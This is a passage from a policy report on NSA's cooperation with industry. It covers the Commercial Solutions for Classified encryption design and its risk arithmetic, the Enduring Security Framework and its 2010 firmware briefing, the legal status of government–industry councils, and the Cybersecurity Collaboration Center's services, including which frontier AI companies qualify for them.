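| Data at Rest | Stored data on a device that is switched off or that nobody has yet unlocked | 5.1.0, March 2026 |
| Tactical | Portable networks on or near the battlefield | 1.0.0, 1 July 2024 |

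An agency may build the system itself, but NSA strongly recommends hiring a "trusted integrator", a firm it has vetted for this work. NSA's *Trusted Integrator List* ranges from IBM to small specialists. At least one member of the integrator's team must have a clearance that matches the data the system will handle.

The agency must register the system before using it. NSA's *Solution Registration* describes a preliminary meeting, after which the agency submits network diagrams, a description of how it will operate the system and a completed checklist. An NSA specialist compares these with the package. Two technical boards examine any deviation from the package, and the leaders of NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate decide whether to accept it. Registrations and deviation approvals each last one year, and NSA warns that it may not approve the same deviation again.

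An authorizing official in the customer's organization makes the final decision to accept the risk and is formally responsible for letting the system operate. The official signs the registration form, and NSA replies with a letter of acknowledgement, which the official considers alongside matters such as patching and user training. The Deputy National Manager, an NSA official, accepts the risk inherent in the published design, while the authorizing official is responsible for whether the actual system follows it.

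### A laptop on a hotel network

Suppose a government employee needs to open a Secret document on a laptop in a hotel. Under the Mobile Access package, the laptop sets up two encrypted tunnels, one inside the other. The outer tunnel uses IPsec, a standard for encrypting internet traffic. The inner tunnel uses either IPsec or TLS, the standard that protects most websites. If supplier A makes the products for the outer tunnel and supplier B makes those for the inner one, B's software encrypts each part of the document the laptop sends, and A's software then encrypts the result.

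At the other end, the traffic passes through an outer firewall to A's gateway, which removes the outer encryption. It then goes through a "gray" firewall to B's gateway, which removes the inner encryption, and through a last firewall to the classified network. NSA names the zones along the way by colour.

| Zone | Where it is | What someone watching there can see |
|---|---|---|
| Black | The hotel Wi-Fi and the internet, as far as A's gateway | Data under two layers of encryption, the addresses of the laptop's connection and of A's gateway, and the amount and timing of traffic |
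| Gray | Between A's gateway and B's gateway | Data under one layer of encryption, and the addresses used inside the outer tunnel |
| Red | The classified network behind B's gateway | The document itself |

If a hacker uses a flaw in A's gateway to take it over, he reaches the gray zone. He still can't read the document, but he can now attack B's gateway, which he couldn't reach from the internet. To take that over too, he has to find and use a second flaw, in a different product, before the network's monitoring detects him. NSA's *Mobile Access Capability Package* (2019) required the firewalls and gateways to be physically separate, so taking over one machine doesn't give him control of the next.

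Both tunnels end on the laptop, so malicious software already running there can read the document just as the employee can. The design also doesn't stop someone with legitimate access to the classified network from copying files. The Data at Rest package covers the theft of a laptop that is switched off. It requires two independent layers of encryption on the stored data, but NSA cautions that these protect only the data's confidentiality. They can't guarantee that a laptop is still safe to use after someone else has had it, so each organization has to decide when to treat a device as lost.

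### What the second layer is worth

How much a second layer helps depends on how likely the two are to fail together. NSA's public documents don't give failure probabilities, so the numbers below are purely illustrative. Let *p* be the probability that an attacker can break a given layer through a flaw of its own, and *c* the probability that some shared flaw opens both at once. Both layers fail if there is a shared flaw, or if there is none and the attacker breaks each layer separately:

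P(both fail) = c + (1 − c)p²

If *p* is 0.05 and the layers are independent (*c* = 0), both fail with probability 0.0025, or one in 400. If *c* is 0.01, the probability that both fail rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0025, which is about 0.0125, or one in 80. That is five times the probability with independent layers, and four-fifths of it comes from the shared flaw. The second layer is still well worth having, since a single layer would fail with probability of about 0.06.

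In this example, making the layers more different helps more than making each one stronger. Halving *p* reduces the chance of a double failure from 0.0125 to 0.0106, while halving *c* reduces it to 0.0075.

The formula also slightly underestimates the chance that both layers fail, because it assumes the same *p* for every attacker. Suppose that half of all attackers can break each layer with probability 0.1 and the other half can't break either. The average *p* is still 0.05, but even without a shared flaw, both layers now fail with probability 0.005, twice as often as before. An attacker who can break one layer is more likely than average to break the other. This matters for protection against states, because the second layer adds least against the most capable attackers.

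NSA tries to reduce *c* mainly through its rules on suppliers. The 2019 Mobile Access package required the outer gateway and the inner encryption to come either from different manufacturers, neither a subsidiary of the other, or from one manufacturer whose two products NSA had found sufficiently independent. To qualify, NSA says, the single manufacturer must document the similarities and differences between the products, including their code, cryptographic libraries and hardware, and development teams. The code must differ significantly, and the manufacturer must also document measures to ensure that supply-chain risk is no greater than with two vendors.

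NSA accepts products from two different manufacturers as sufficiently independent, but requires a single manufacturer supplying both to list the components they share. Different manufacturers may well use the same open-source code, though. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 was in OpenSSL, a free encryption library, and affected products from many companies, so two manufacturers' products could both have contained it. It would make sense to ask every pair of manufacturers for the same list.

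The 2026 Data at Rest package adds a design in which both layers are software that encrypts the whole disk. Earlier designs paired different kinds of product, such as disk encryption with file encryption. Two products of the same kind do the same job at the same point in the computer, so they may share more weaknesses, depending on the products.

### What industry receives

Manufacturers get a precise statement of what the government wants and the tests a laboratory will apply. They can influence the requirements by joining the groups that write Protection Profiles or by commenting on NSA's draft capability packages. Anyone can look up certified products on NIAP's public list, including banks and AI companies that have no classified data.

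The market matters at least as much as the text of the specifications. Federal policy requires agencies to buy evaluated products for national security systems, and NSA supplies contract language for this. If a Protection Profile exists and a wanted product has not passed it, the buyer is to direct the vendor to have the product tested. When buying commercial products to protect classified data, the buyer must choose from the Components List. Vendors therefore need an evaluation to sell products for these systems. NSA had a patent and a good design for NetTop, but no comparable way to make anyone buy it.

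Companies have responded by spending their own money. Davis (2020), in *Is the CSfC Program Growing?*, reports that his employer, the defense supplier Curtiss-Wright, was investing significantly in encryption products well ahead of customers' needs. He had products to promote, but vendors in the program are supposed to invest early. Under the Type 1 system, they generally started building after they had a contract.

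### The risk assessment stays classified

Each capability package has a classified risk assessment. NSA shares these assessments with government customers on request and through SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for Secret information, and JWICS, its Top Secret counterpart. The public therefore gets the design but not NSA's analysis of how an attacker might still defeat it.

The early packages may have been somewhat more open. In 2012 NSA said that a package would include an assessment of the remaining risks, and that it would publish the package on its unclassified website. NSA's public *Multisite VPN Capability Package* from that year had sections on insider threats and supply-chain threats. But general descriptions of threats are easy to publish, and they don't show that NSA ever published its full analysis of a design.

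The risk assessments missing from the public package have practical value to the people who build these systems. NSA requires integrators' staff to hold clearances that let them receive the assessments and "adequately address vulnerabilities". An integrator also needs access to a secure facility, its own or someone else's, to receive the assessments and, where necessary, to "test for classified vulnerabilities". At least some of the assessments therefore seem to describe specific weaknesses that a builder can test for and address. An outsider who follows the public package exactly may leave those weaknesses open.

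### A private company without a government sponsor

Such a company can copy the design. Four of the five packages are on NSA's open website, along with the annexes and the Components List, and the products are commercial. NSA does not offer the fifth, the Tactical package, for download and asks interested people to enquire about it. To send model weights between two data centres, a company could follow the Multi-Site Connectivity package, which uses two nested tunnels from different suppliers, and hire its own engineers to build it.

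As far as the published rules show, a company that only protects its own data can't register a solution it builds from the public specifications. Registration is for systems that are part of national security systems or protect the information in them, and NSA describes its customers as military services, intelligence agencies and other federal bodies. The form needs the signature of an authorizing official, and such a company has nobody who could sign. Even integrators must go through a government customer. If a company handles classified data under a government contract, the sponsoring agency could bring the system that handles the data into the program, but this would not cover the company's ordinary research network.

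The company can't see the risk assessment either, since it has no account on the classified networks and is not a government customer. Hiring a trusted integrator would not give it access. The integrator might know the contents from its government work, but it could not share them with a client that lacks clearances.

Without registration, the company also misses later warnings. In 2012 NSA said it would alert registered customers to problems such as a newly discovered flaw in a product they used. The alert might explain the added risk until a patch was ready, or recommend a small configuration change to reduce the risk in the meantime. An unregistered company would have to depend on manufacturers and public advisories, which may come later or leave out detail.

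A company can, however, enter the program as a supplier. The published steps for manufacturers are an evaluation, a questionnaire and an agreement with NSA, with no mention of a government sponsor or a clearance. Supplying the program gives the company a market for its products but does little to help it protect its own secrets.

### Use, costs and delays

Public counts of CSfC systems are scarce. Davis published NSA figures showing that the number of approved systems rose from 20 in February 2019 to 51 in February 2020. He called this a 255% increase, but it is 155%, because 51 is 255% of 20. On each date, another 45 systems were going through approval. These are small numbers for a program running since at least 2012, though one system might serve a single office or thousands of people.

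During the COVID-19 pandemic, a team at Fort Gordon, an Army base in Georgia, used the program to give commanders remote access when they could not all work on site, according to FedTech (2021). By 2023 the program was being extended to cloud services and to equipment on aircraft and submarines, according to FedTech's *How the NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified Program Continues to Evolve* (2023). That article, which comes from CDW•G, argues that policy is now a greater barrier than technology and calls for faster approvals. CDW•G is a trusted integrator, so faster approvals would benefit its business.

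NSA describes the savings from competition as "potential", and in 2012 it pointed out that it does not control what a system costs. NSA and NIAP charge nothing for overseeing evaluations, but vendors pay the laboratories and presumably recover the money from their customers. The costs also recur, because listings expire after two or three years and registrations after one.

An agency that uses an existing package without changes can move fairly fast, but new designs take much longer. NSA's *CSfC Main Capability Package & Annex Schedule* shows that the Tactical package was in preparation in December 2020, with no release date set. NSA approved it more than three and a half years later, in July 2024. An agency whose needs didn't fit the existing packages could therefore wait nearly as long as it once did for a Type 1 device. It could also have asked for a deviation, but NSA warns that deviations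 slow registration.

An evaluated product can still have flaws, because the laboratory checks it against the requirements in the profile and may miss a programming error elsewhere. NSA evidently expects this, since it requires manufacturers to help fix flaws and has a procedure for warning customers. When a flaw appears in one layer, the other should keep the data safe until a patch arrives. This is probably the design's greatest practical benefit, because few organizations can install every patch immediately.

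### The move to quantum-resistant algorithms

Two different products may still rely on the same mathematics. In CSfC, both tunnels use public-key algorithms from an NSA-approved list, such as RSA and elliptic-curve methods, to exchange keys and check who is at the other end. A large enough quantum computer could break all of these, as could a mathematical breakthrough of the kind some intelligence officials now fear from AI research. In the formula, either would be a shared flaw, and buying from different manufacturers would not help. An attacker can also record encrypted traffic today and wait for the means to read it, so the problem is urgent for secrets that must be kept for decades.

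NSA has changed its lists of approved algorithms accordingly. *CNSA2 Cert and CRL Profile* (Jenkins, 2026) describes the first list, Suite B, as establishing the use of commercial algorithms for classified information. It describes the first Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite (CNSA 1.0) as a bridge, and CNSA 2.0 as meant to resist quantum computers fully. NSA published CNSA 2.0 in September 2022. *NSA Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0*, an unofficial timeline by PQC Mandate Tracker, lists January 2025 as the deadline for vendors to begin the change for software and firmware, and January 2026 for network equipment.

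The capability packages have followed more slowly. On 20 May 2025, NSA published drafts on key management and quantum-resistant cryptography and asked for comments by 25 July. The final versions of the main packages for data in transit are dated 27 March 2026, three and a half years after CNSA 2.0 came out. The new algorithms are still "objective" requirements, which means that NSA prefers them and may make them compulsory in a later version, but a system using the older algorithms can still comply.

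Part of the delay is procedural. Before a product with the new algorithms can join the Components List, NIAP has to write the algorithms into Protection Profiles, manufacturers have to implement them, and laboratories have to test the products. That work is still under way. In August 2026, Corsec, a firm that helps vendors get products certified, included a NIAP policy on implementing quantum-resistant cryptography in its news for the month.

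For agencies that can't wait, NSA offers an older method in its annex on symmetric keys. The two ends of a tunnel share a secret key in advance, so they don't have to rely on the vulnerable public-key exchange. The agency has to generate these keys, deliver them securely and replace them, which becomes laborious as the number of devices grows. The annex is public, and a private company could use the same technique between a few fixed sites without much trouble.

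## The Enduring Security Framework: classified briefings and joint guidance

Unlike SELinux and most of the capability packages, which NSA publishes for anyone to use, the Enduring Security Framework (ESF) begins with information the agency can't publish. Officials tell a small group of company executives about a secret threat, and engineers from government and industry then work out a defence. If all goes well, the result is a change to commercial products or a document that people without clearances can read.

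### Chief executives, technology chiefs and working panels

The framework grew out of informal round tables that Gordon England, then deputy secretary of defense, held with industry, and concerns at the committee that reviews foreign investment in US companies. According to a booklet on the framework's first 15 years, available from CISA, NSA was assigned in October 2008 to set it up with the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and its executives first met in January 2009. NSA's *Enduring Security Framework (ESF)* lists the bodies that chartered the framework: the Department of Defense, DHS, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the councils that represent the information technology, communications and defense industries. NSA runs the framework's business as its secretariat but does not formally own it.

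An Executive Steering Group sets the direction. Its members are chief executives, the deputy secretaries of defense and homeland security, and the director of national intelligence. Below it, the directors of NSA and CISA and the companies' chief technology officers choose specific problems and oversee the work. Panels of government and industry specialists study each problem and write the recommendations. Industry membership grew from 13 in 2010 to 34 in 2023.

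In the early years, chief executives came to Washington two or three times a year and received a top-secret clearance for one day. They could then go home and order engineers to fix something, but presumably could not tell engineers without clearances the secret reason. The panels therefore had to turn the secret into a technical problem that those engineers could work on.

The public learns very little about these meetings. CISA's *Cross-Sector Enduring Security Framework Working Group Executive Steering Group Agenda* (2019) divides a four-hour session under headings such as "Defining the Problem" and "Emerging Response" but does not name the problem. Later agendas are a little more informative. CISA's *Cross-Sector Enduring Security Framework Working Group Agenda* (2024), for a February meeting, lists briefings by NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate and the FBI, a panel on AI, and a discussion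 of programming languages that prevent common memory errors.

### The firmware briefing of 2010

The framework's best-known case became public in May 2012, when NPR, the US public radio network, broadcast Michigan Public's *Cyber Briefings 'Scare The Bejeezus' Out Of CEOs*. In spring 2010, computer company executives attended a secret session with defense, homeland security and intelligence officials, including General Keith Alexander, who led both NSA and the military's Cyber Command. According to a participant, officials told the executives, "We can turn your computer into a brick."

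The danger was in the firmware, the low-level software that starts a computer and controls its hardware. On the PCs of the time, the main part was the BIOS, which is stored in a chip on the motherboard and runs before Windows or any other operating system. Manufacturers need a way to update it, and on many machines a program with administrator rights could write to the chip without proving that the update came from the manufacturer. An attacker who had broken into such a machine could overwrite the chip with meaningless data, and the computer would not start again. Reinstalling Windows wouldn't help, because the damage was in the chip. Someone would have to reprogram the chip or replace the board, which could take weeks in an office with ten thousand identical computers.

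Several of the story's sources said the manufacturers already knew about the design flaw but had not realized that an adversary could get in and use it to destroy the machine. The manufacturers ordered their computers reconfigured to close it. The story gives no technical details of the change. According to the framework's booklet, a panel worked on the BIOS from September 2010 to June 2011, wrote security requirements for desktop computers and servers, and developed ways for a machine to report whether anyone had tampered with its firmware. In emails that Al Jazeera America published in 2014, Alexander named Intel, AMD, Hewlett-Packard, Dell and Microsoft as the main companies in the BIOS effort.

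In April 2011, while the panel was still at work, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *BIOS Protection Guidelines*. Under the guidelines, a computer should accept a BIOS update only if it carries a valid digital signature from an approved source. The chip must block all other writes, and no other program may be able to bypass the check. A manufacturer may also allow unsigned firmware to be installed for repairs, but only by someone physically at the machine. With these rules in place, the attacker's program could still run on the computer, but it could not overwrite the BIOS without a valid signature.

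The guidelines became an international standard in 2015. They describe a general danger and don't mention a secret briefing, so it is hard to establish exactly how much the framework contributed to them. But the dates and subject matter overlap so closely that some connection is likely. The protection depends on how well each manufacturer implements it. In 2013, MITRE researchers bypassed the signature check on some Dell laptops by exploiting a programming error in the update code.

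### Was the threat real, and was it new?

Officials have described the threat in increasingly alarming terms. In the 2012 story, government research had found that an adversary "could conceivably" destroy computers this way. In December 2013 Debora Plunkett, then head of NSA's defensive side, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that an analyst had seen that a foreign state intended to develop and use such an attack. The programme said the state was China. Anne Neuberger, the framework's first chief, writes in the booklet that the effort protected millions of machines "against an imminent threat". None of them offered evidence that outsiders could examine. The CBS interview came six months after Edward Snowden's disclosures of NSA surveillance, when the agency needed a success to talk about. Robert Graham, a security consultant, was among the specialists who complained that the account was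 too vague to check.

The idea was not new, and a well-informed engineer could have known without classified information that firmware was a weak point. In 1999 a virus called CIH, or Chernobyl, overwrote the BIOS on many home and office computers and left them unable to start. In 2009 two teams of researchers showed at public conferences how to put malicious code into a BIOS, one of them on an Intel machine that checked signatures.

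NSA's defenders can answer that CIH worked only on certain motherboards, while a state could prepare attacks for the whole range of machines in US offices. States later showed that they were willing to carry out this kind of attack. In December 2015, hackers who cut electricity in parts of Ukraine also overwrote the firmware of devices that connected substations to the control network, permanently disabling them. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over that attack.

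We think the flaw was real and worth fixing, but the plot remains unproven. The secret part of the briefing probably mattered less for its technical content than for its effect on the executives who heard it. "We scare the bejeezus out of them," one government participant told NPR. Signed updates cost money, and few customers chose a computer for its BIOS, so a manufacturer that acted alone had little to gain. The officials got competing firms to act at about the same time. NSA's offensive work helped somewhat, because the briefings also covered cyberweapons that NSA and Cyber Command had developed for use against foreign targets. A chief executive is more likely to believe an attack is possible when the speaker's own organization can carry it out.

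### Google's request for help

A company that has been attacked may want individual help rather than help through a group. In January 2010, Google disclosed that intruders in China had stolen some of its intellectual property and had also targeted at least twenty other large companies. Three weeks later, the Washington Post reported that Google and NSA were finalizing an agreement for the agency to help analyse the attack. The newspaper's unnamed sources said that NSA would not see users' searches or emails and that Google would not share proprietary data.

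The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for NSA's records of any such arrangement. NSA refused to say whether it had any records. The group sued, and in May 2012 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the agency.

The court relied on a 1959 law that lets NSA withhold information about its functions and activities. The court reasoned that if NSA admitted having records about a weakness in Google's products, outsiders could learn whether the agency thought the weakness endangered government systems. The privacy group argued that an unsolicited message from Google was not an NSA activity. The judges thought companies might stop contacting NSA if they knew their messages could become public. They did not decide whether an agreement existed, and neither NSA nor Google has confirmed one.

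The ruling gives companies some assurance that NSA can keep their requests for help secret, but it also means outsiders can't tell how often companies ask or what they get. ESF is more open, since the government acknowledges it and publishes some of its work. Google also dealt with ESF. In emails published by Al Jazeera America, Alexander invited Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, to a classified briefing on mobile security in 2012.

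### The public papers since 2021

For its first 12 years, the framework published nothing under its own name. Its panels worked on subjects including mobile devices, destructive malware, insider threats and the accuracy of network clocks, and passed their results to members or other agencies. According to the booklet, the first "publicly attributed" product was a May 2021 paper on 5G mobile networks. Later products appear on NSA's website.

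| Subject | Published | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Threats to 5G networks, and security of the cloud systems that run them | 2021 | Network operators and cloud providers |
| Software supply chains | 2022 and 2023 | Software developers, suppliers and customers |
| 5G "slicing", which runs several virtual networks on the same equipment | December 2022 and July 2023 | Network operators and equipment makers |
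| Login systems and access rights | March and October 2023 | Administrators and vendors |
| Taking part in international standards bodies | July 2024 | Government, industry and universities |

HSToday, a magazine on homeland security, describes the five 5G papers of 2021 as "threat informed". That may well be true of the choice of subjects, but it's much harder to find a fact in the papers that only an intelligence agency could have known. The first 5G paper acknowledges that it draws on considerable existing research, both public and private. The threats it lists include foreign influence over technical standards, counterfeit parts, and old equipment that new networks still have to support. Specialists had discussed all of these openly for years.

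The supply-chain papers recommend that developers protect the machines on which they build software, check code from outside and sign what they release. They also recommend that suppliers and customers use a "software bill of materials", a list of the components in a program. This is sound advice, but the reasons for it were public. News had broken in December 2020 that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, a maker of network software, and security companies had published detailed analyses of how it was done.

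NSA could still have used classified knowledge to decide what to include. Readers can't see how it made those choices, so they can't use them to set priorities. If the agency knows that attackers rely heavily on three of thirty listed weaknesses, a paper that gives all thirty the same weight omits the most useful information.

The 2011 BIOS guidelines also contained no secret information, but a small number of manufacturers had heard the secret reason for them and could change nearly every new business computer. The 5G and supply-chain papers are written for thousands of organizations that never attended a briefing. They may be useful as a checklist that competitors and government agree on, though it is unclear how many companies changed anything because of them.

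### What legal cover the meetings need

A federal agency that regularly asks a group of outsiders for joint advice normally comes under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires it to announce the meetings, open them to the public and make the materials available. These requirements would defeat the purpose of ESF. Congress allowed DHS to exempt advisory committees from the act, and in 2006 DHS used this power to create the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). NSA ran ESF under CIPAC's authority.

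CIPAC's protection was narrower than people often assume. CISA (2024) explained in a guide to the council that meetings held only to give information or briefings did not need CIPAC. Officials could therefore warn executives about bricked computers without it, but a panel that met to agree on recommendations needed it. CIPAC's records were also subject to the Freedom of Information Act, although agencies could withhold classified information and trade secrets. A former CISA official, writing in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, calls the belief that the records were exempt "a common misconception".

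Companies also worry about lawsuits, for instance under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Industry leaders told Cybersecurity Dive that they had relied on a liability provision in CIPAC to speak candidly. CISA's guide covers ethics rules and public records in detail but does not mention such a provision. The closed meetings may have made participants feel more legally protected than they were under the rules.

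A separate law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, does protect companies from liability when they share "cyber threat indicators", such as the internet addresses an attacker uses, with the government or other companies, provided they follow the act's conditions. The act also has its own exemptions from antitrust and public-records law. *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, explains that CIPAC protected joint conversations while the 2015 act protects the sharing of indicators. A panel whose members bring evidence of attacks on their own networks could well need both protections.

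### The end of CIPAC and its replacement

DHS terminated CIPAC in a notice dated 12 March 2025, following a presidential order the previous month that cut back federal bodies. Two days later, CISA told industry representatives that it planned to regain the same authorities "through some other name", according to a source quoted by Friedman (2025) in *CISA considers options to rework critical infrastructure partnership structure*. Doing so took more than 15 months. In the meantime, the oil and gas industry refused to give the government the findings of a cybersecurity working group and cancelled a spring meeting, because its leaders no longer knew what they could safely share.

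On 30 June 2026, DHS announced the replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). The notice, quoted in CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, lists intelligence officials among the government representatives who may take part and exempts ANCHOR-CI from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. ANCHOR-CI will run for two years at first, and DHS can renew it.

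Under CIPAC each industry chose its own representatives, but CISA's director must now approve every member. ANCHOR-CI also allows councils that cut across industries, which would suit a body like ESF. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* notes that the new structure could include cloud providers, data centre operators and advanced technology firms, which did not fit naturally into the old one. It adds that the notice leaves membership procedures, ethics rules and record-keeping to later documents.

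Reports disagree on whether ANCHOR-CI protects companies as well as CIPAC did. FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) says that it preserves CIPAC's legal protections, while Smart Cities Dive reports that CIPAC's liability protections are missing. FDD may mean only the exemption from open-meeting rules, which ANCHOR-CI clearly keeps. The 2015 act gives companies that share indicators firmer liability protection, though it has had problems too.

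### The 2015 law in December 2026

Congress let the act lapse at the end of September 2025 and later revived it through short extensions. The latest extension moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The act is therefore in force as of 5 December, but it will expire on 11 December unless Congress extends it again.

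Banks, utilities and other industries want the annual defense authorization bill to keep the protections in place until 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). His objection has little to do with companies sharing signs of an attack, but their lawyers still have to plan for the law to lapse at short notice.

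### Does the framework still meet?

The group's last meeting with a public agenda was on 5 December 2024. It lasted 90 minutes and was mainly about quantum-resistant cryptography. NSA last announced an ESF paper in July 2024. CISA has marked the page with the agendas as outdated and archived it, citing the end of CIPAC. In November 2026, NSA's *Enduring Security Framework* page had a heading but no text, and the site's menu listed the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center's other programs but not ESF.

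Some evidence points the other way. *Exhibit Digital Resources*, NSA's list of materials for conference visitors, still included the framework in September 2026, and an older NSA page online in July described it in the present tense. But government websites often keep old text for years, and a blank page may be a technical fault, so neither is strong evidence.

The missing agendas don't prove much either. CIPAC's rules required DHS to post an agenda for each meeting, and that duty ended with CIPAC. Officials could have kept briefing executives in secret, since briefings never needed CIPAC's legal protection. The lack of new papers is stronger evidence, because NSA had released several a year in 2022 and 2023. But the papers stopped more than seven months before CIPAC ended, so the loss of legal protection can't fully explain why. The framework's public work has most likely been dormant since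 the end of 2024. Classified briefings may have continued, under this name or another, and since July 2026 DHS has had the legal means to bring the panels back.

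## The Cybersecurity Collaboration Center: daily exchange with companies

The Enduring Security Framework brought executives together a few times a year. NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, set up in 2020, connects the agency's analysts with companies' security staff so that they can exchange information during an attack. The center also offers defense suppliers free security services, and since 2023 it has housed NSA's AI security unit.

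### From a secret lead to a shared warning

NSA and the companies see different parts of an attack. NSA spies on foreign targets and may learn which product a hacking group is studying, but it doesn't routinely watch the inside of American companies' networks. The companies can search their own records, but they often don't know which of millions of events to look at.

At a conference in September 2024, Jami Wise, deputy chief of NSA's China Strategy Center, outlined a case that began with an intelligence lead (Washington Times, 2024). The reported account leaves gaps, so the second, fourth and fifth steps below draw on NSA's general descriptions of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center's work.

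1. NSA knew that attackers were targeting a specific capability offered by one of the center's partners.
2. NSA took the problem to industry through the center. For this it needs an unclassified hint. It might, for example, ask a company to look for unusual logins on a certain type of device without explaining where the tip came from.
3. NSA bought one of the devices and gave it to its own technical experts. At the same time, it worked with four companies to reduce the threat and deal with the flaw.
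4. The companies search their own network data for signs that match the hint and report what they find. NSA compares this with its intelligence and can send back better clues.
5. Once there is a fix or a way to detect the attackers, NSA and its partners can warn everyone else.

NSA provided the lead and did the laboratory work, while the companies presumably knew the affected systems and could change them. Wise didn't name the product or the companies, and the newspaper's account doesn't mention a public advisory.

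The public side of the case of Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group found in US infrastructure in 2023, is better documented. CISA, NSA and other agencies followed the first advisory, in May 2023, with a second in February 2024. The second warned that the group was preparing to disrupt industrial equipment in a crisis, and it came with a technical guide to finding such intruders. The companies' data mattered a great deal because the group used tools already on the machines, which left defenders little malware to search for. They had to notice an ordinary command at an odd hour or from the wrong account, and only the company knows what is normal on its network. The center later helped a partner discover that Volt Typhoon was targeting a US security firm that supplies software to the military.

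Companies also send leads to NSA. In another case from fiscal 2024, tips from several companies helped NSA find attackers scanning defense suppliers for a known flaw. The center warned the suppliers before any detectable break-in. Further work with industry uncovered more of the attackers' servers and methods, which NSA attributed to China-sponsored groups.

All these accounts come from NSA, and none names a company that could confirm it. They are plausible, since each side supplies something the other lacks, but an agency will naturally choose successes to publicize. NSA counted about 35,000 "analytical exchanges" over some 800 channels in fiscal 2024, which averaged less than one a week per channel, even though the total was almost a hundred a day.

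A company might worry that working with NSA will make it a target. Kristina Walter, who then led the center, told The Washington Times that foreign states attack these companies whether or not they work with the agency. She also said the companies may do what they want with the information they receive.

### The free services and their results

The center's best-known service filters domain-name lookups. Before connecting to a website, a computer looks up the site's name to get its numerical address. The service compares each name with lists of malicious sites, to which NSA adds its own intelligence, and blocks the connection if it finds a match. An employee who clicks a link in a fraudulent email then can't reach the attacker's site. Malware already on the computer may also be unable to contact its operator.

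NSA began testing the filter in spring 2020 through a commercial provider, which ran it for a group of defense suppliers. Anne Neuberger, then NSA's cybersecurity director, said the filter could reduce malware attacks on a network by 92%, according to FCW's *NSA launches pilot program to secure defense contractors*. The pilot was only about six weeks old and she didn't say how many companies were in it, so the figure is best read as an estimate of what such a filter might achieve.

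Later figures are larger but still hard to interpret. By April 2025 the center had blocked 4 billion malicious domains, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Feds Push for Security by Design in Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2025). Fewer than 400 million domain names are registered, so the figure almost certainly counts blocked lookups, and one infected computer can make thousands of those.

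A smaller figure from NSA is a better measure of what the agency itself adds. Among just over 20 suppliers to the US military's European Command, the center's program blocked 3.4 million threats, and 3.2 million of those blocks (94%) came directly from indicators that NSA had provided. Commercial lists might have caught some of the same sites without NSA's help.

The filter can't recognize a malicious site that nobody has reported, and an attacker can avoid it by connecting directly to a numerical address. It also does little against an employee who copies files onto a disk.

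A second service scans a company's internet-facing systems, as an attacker would, and tells the company what to fix. NSA also extended its support to more than 50 shipping and air carriers that work for the military. It found several contractors with known software flaws that attackers were already trying to exploit. The companies patched their systems within hours of NSA's alert and confirmed that nobody had broken in. This is unusually fast compared with the center's average patching time for critical flaws, which GovCIO Media & Research gives as 33 days, along with a total of 20,000 flaws mitigated. Attackers often exploit a newly announced flaw within days, so a 33-day average leaves them plenty of time to break in. But without figures for similar companies outside the program, it is impossible to tell whether 33 days is an improvement.

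Companies can also receive non-public information about threats to defense suppliers and ask NSA's analysts questions. In fiscal 2024 the agency added automated penetration testing, in which AI-driven software attacks a company's internal network and lists the weaknesses it finds. The company fixes them and reruns the test to check the fixes. Participants in a small pilot found more than 25,000 weaknesses and quickly fixed thousands of the serious ones.

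NSA limits all four services to companies with Department of Defense contracts or access to the department's non-public information, because the program exists to protect sensitive but unclassified defense information on private networks. NSA designed the program mainly for small suppliers that could never match a foreign intelligence service on their own. By the end of fiscal 2024, about 1,000 companies had enrolled, roughly 1% of the defense industrial base.

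### Which frontier AI companies qualify

Under the wording of NSA's rule, six AI companies appear to have qualified to enrol in 2025 because they had contracts with the department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI received agreements worth up to $200 million each in June and July 2025, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon had won places on the department's main cloud contract in 2022. Anthropic's position has been less certain since its dispute with the Pentagon in 2026, although access to non-public defense information would also qualify it. NSA doesn't publish a list of enrolled companies, so it isn't known whether any of the six uses the services.

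A contract also doesn't determine which networks NSA would help protect. OpenAI's agreement, for example, is with a subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector, and the company may keep its most valuable weights on research systems that hold no defense information. NSA's services are also basic measures that a large AI company can buy or build. They may stop a careless mistake from becoming a break-in, but RAND's SL5 concerns attackers who would expect such measures and plan around them.

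Direct contact with NSA's analysts is probably more valuable to these companies. In September 2024 Walter said the center was forming a small number of partnerships with "big frontier companies", which she declined to name. NSA was choosing them by their effect on national security. By April 2025 she described partnerships with the large frontier companies as already in place. When NSA saw someone targeting or abusing a company's platform, it could tell the company and explain how the attackers worked, so the company could add protections.

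"Targeting" could include an attempt to steal weights, while "abuse" means something like using a chatbot to help write malware. Walter didn't say how often NSA had sent either kind of warning. The public evidence shows that a channel for these warnings exists, but not that it has ever stopped a theft.

Companies now send NSA important findings too. On 2 December 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), NSA and CISA said in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some encryption in use. In consultation with the companies, the agencies assessed that there was no immediate and widespread threat. These disclosures give NSA a strong reason of its own to stay in close touch with the companies.

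### What the number of partners shows

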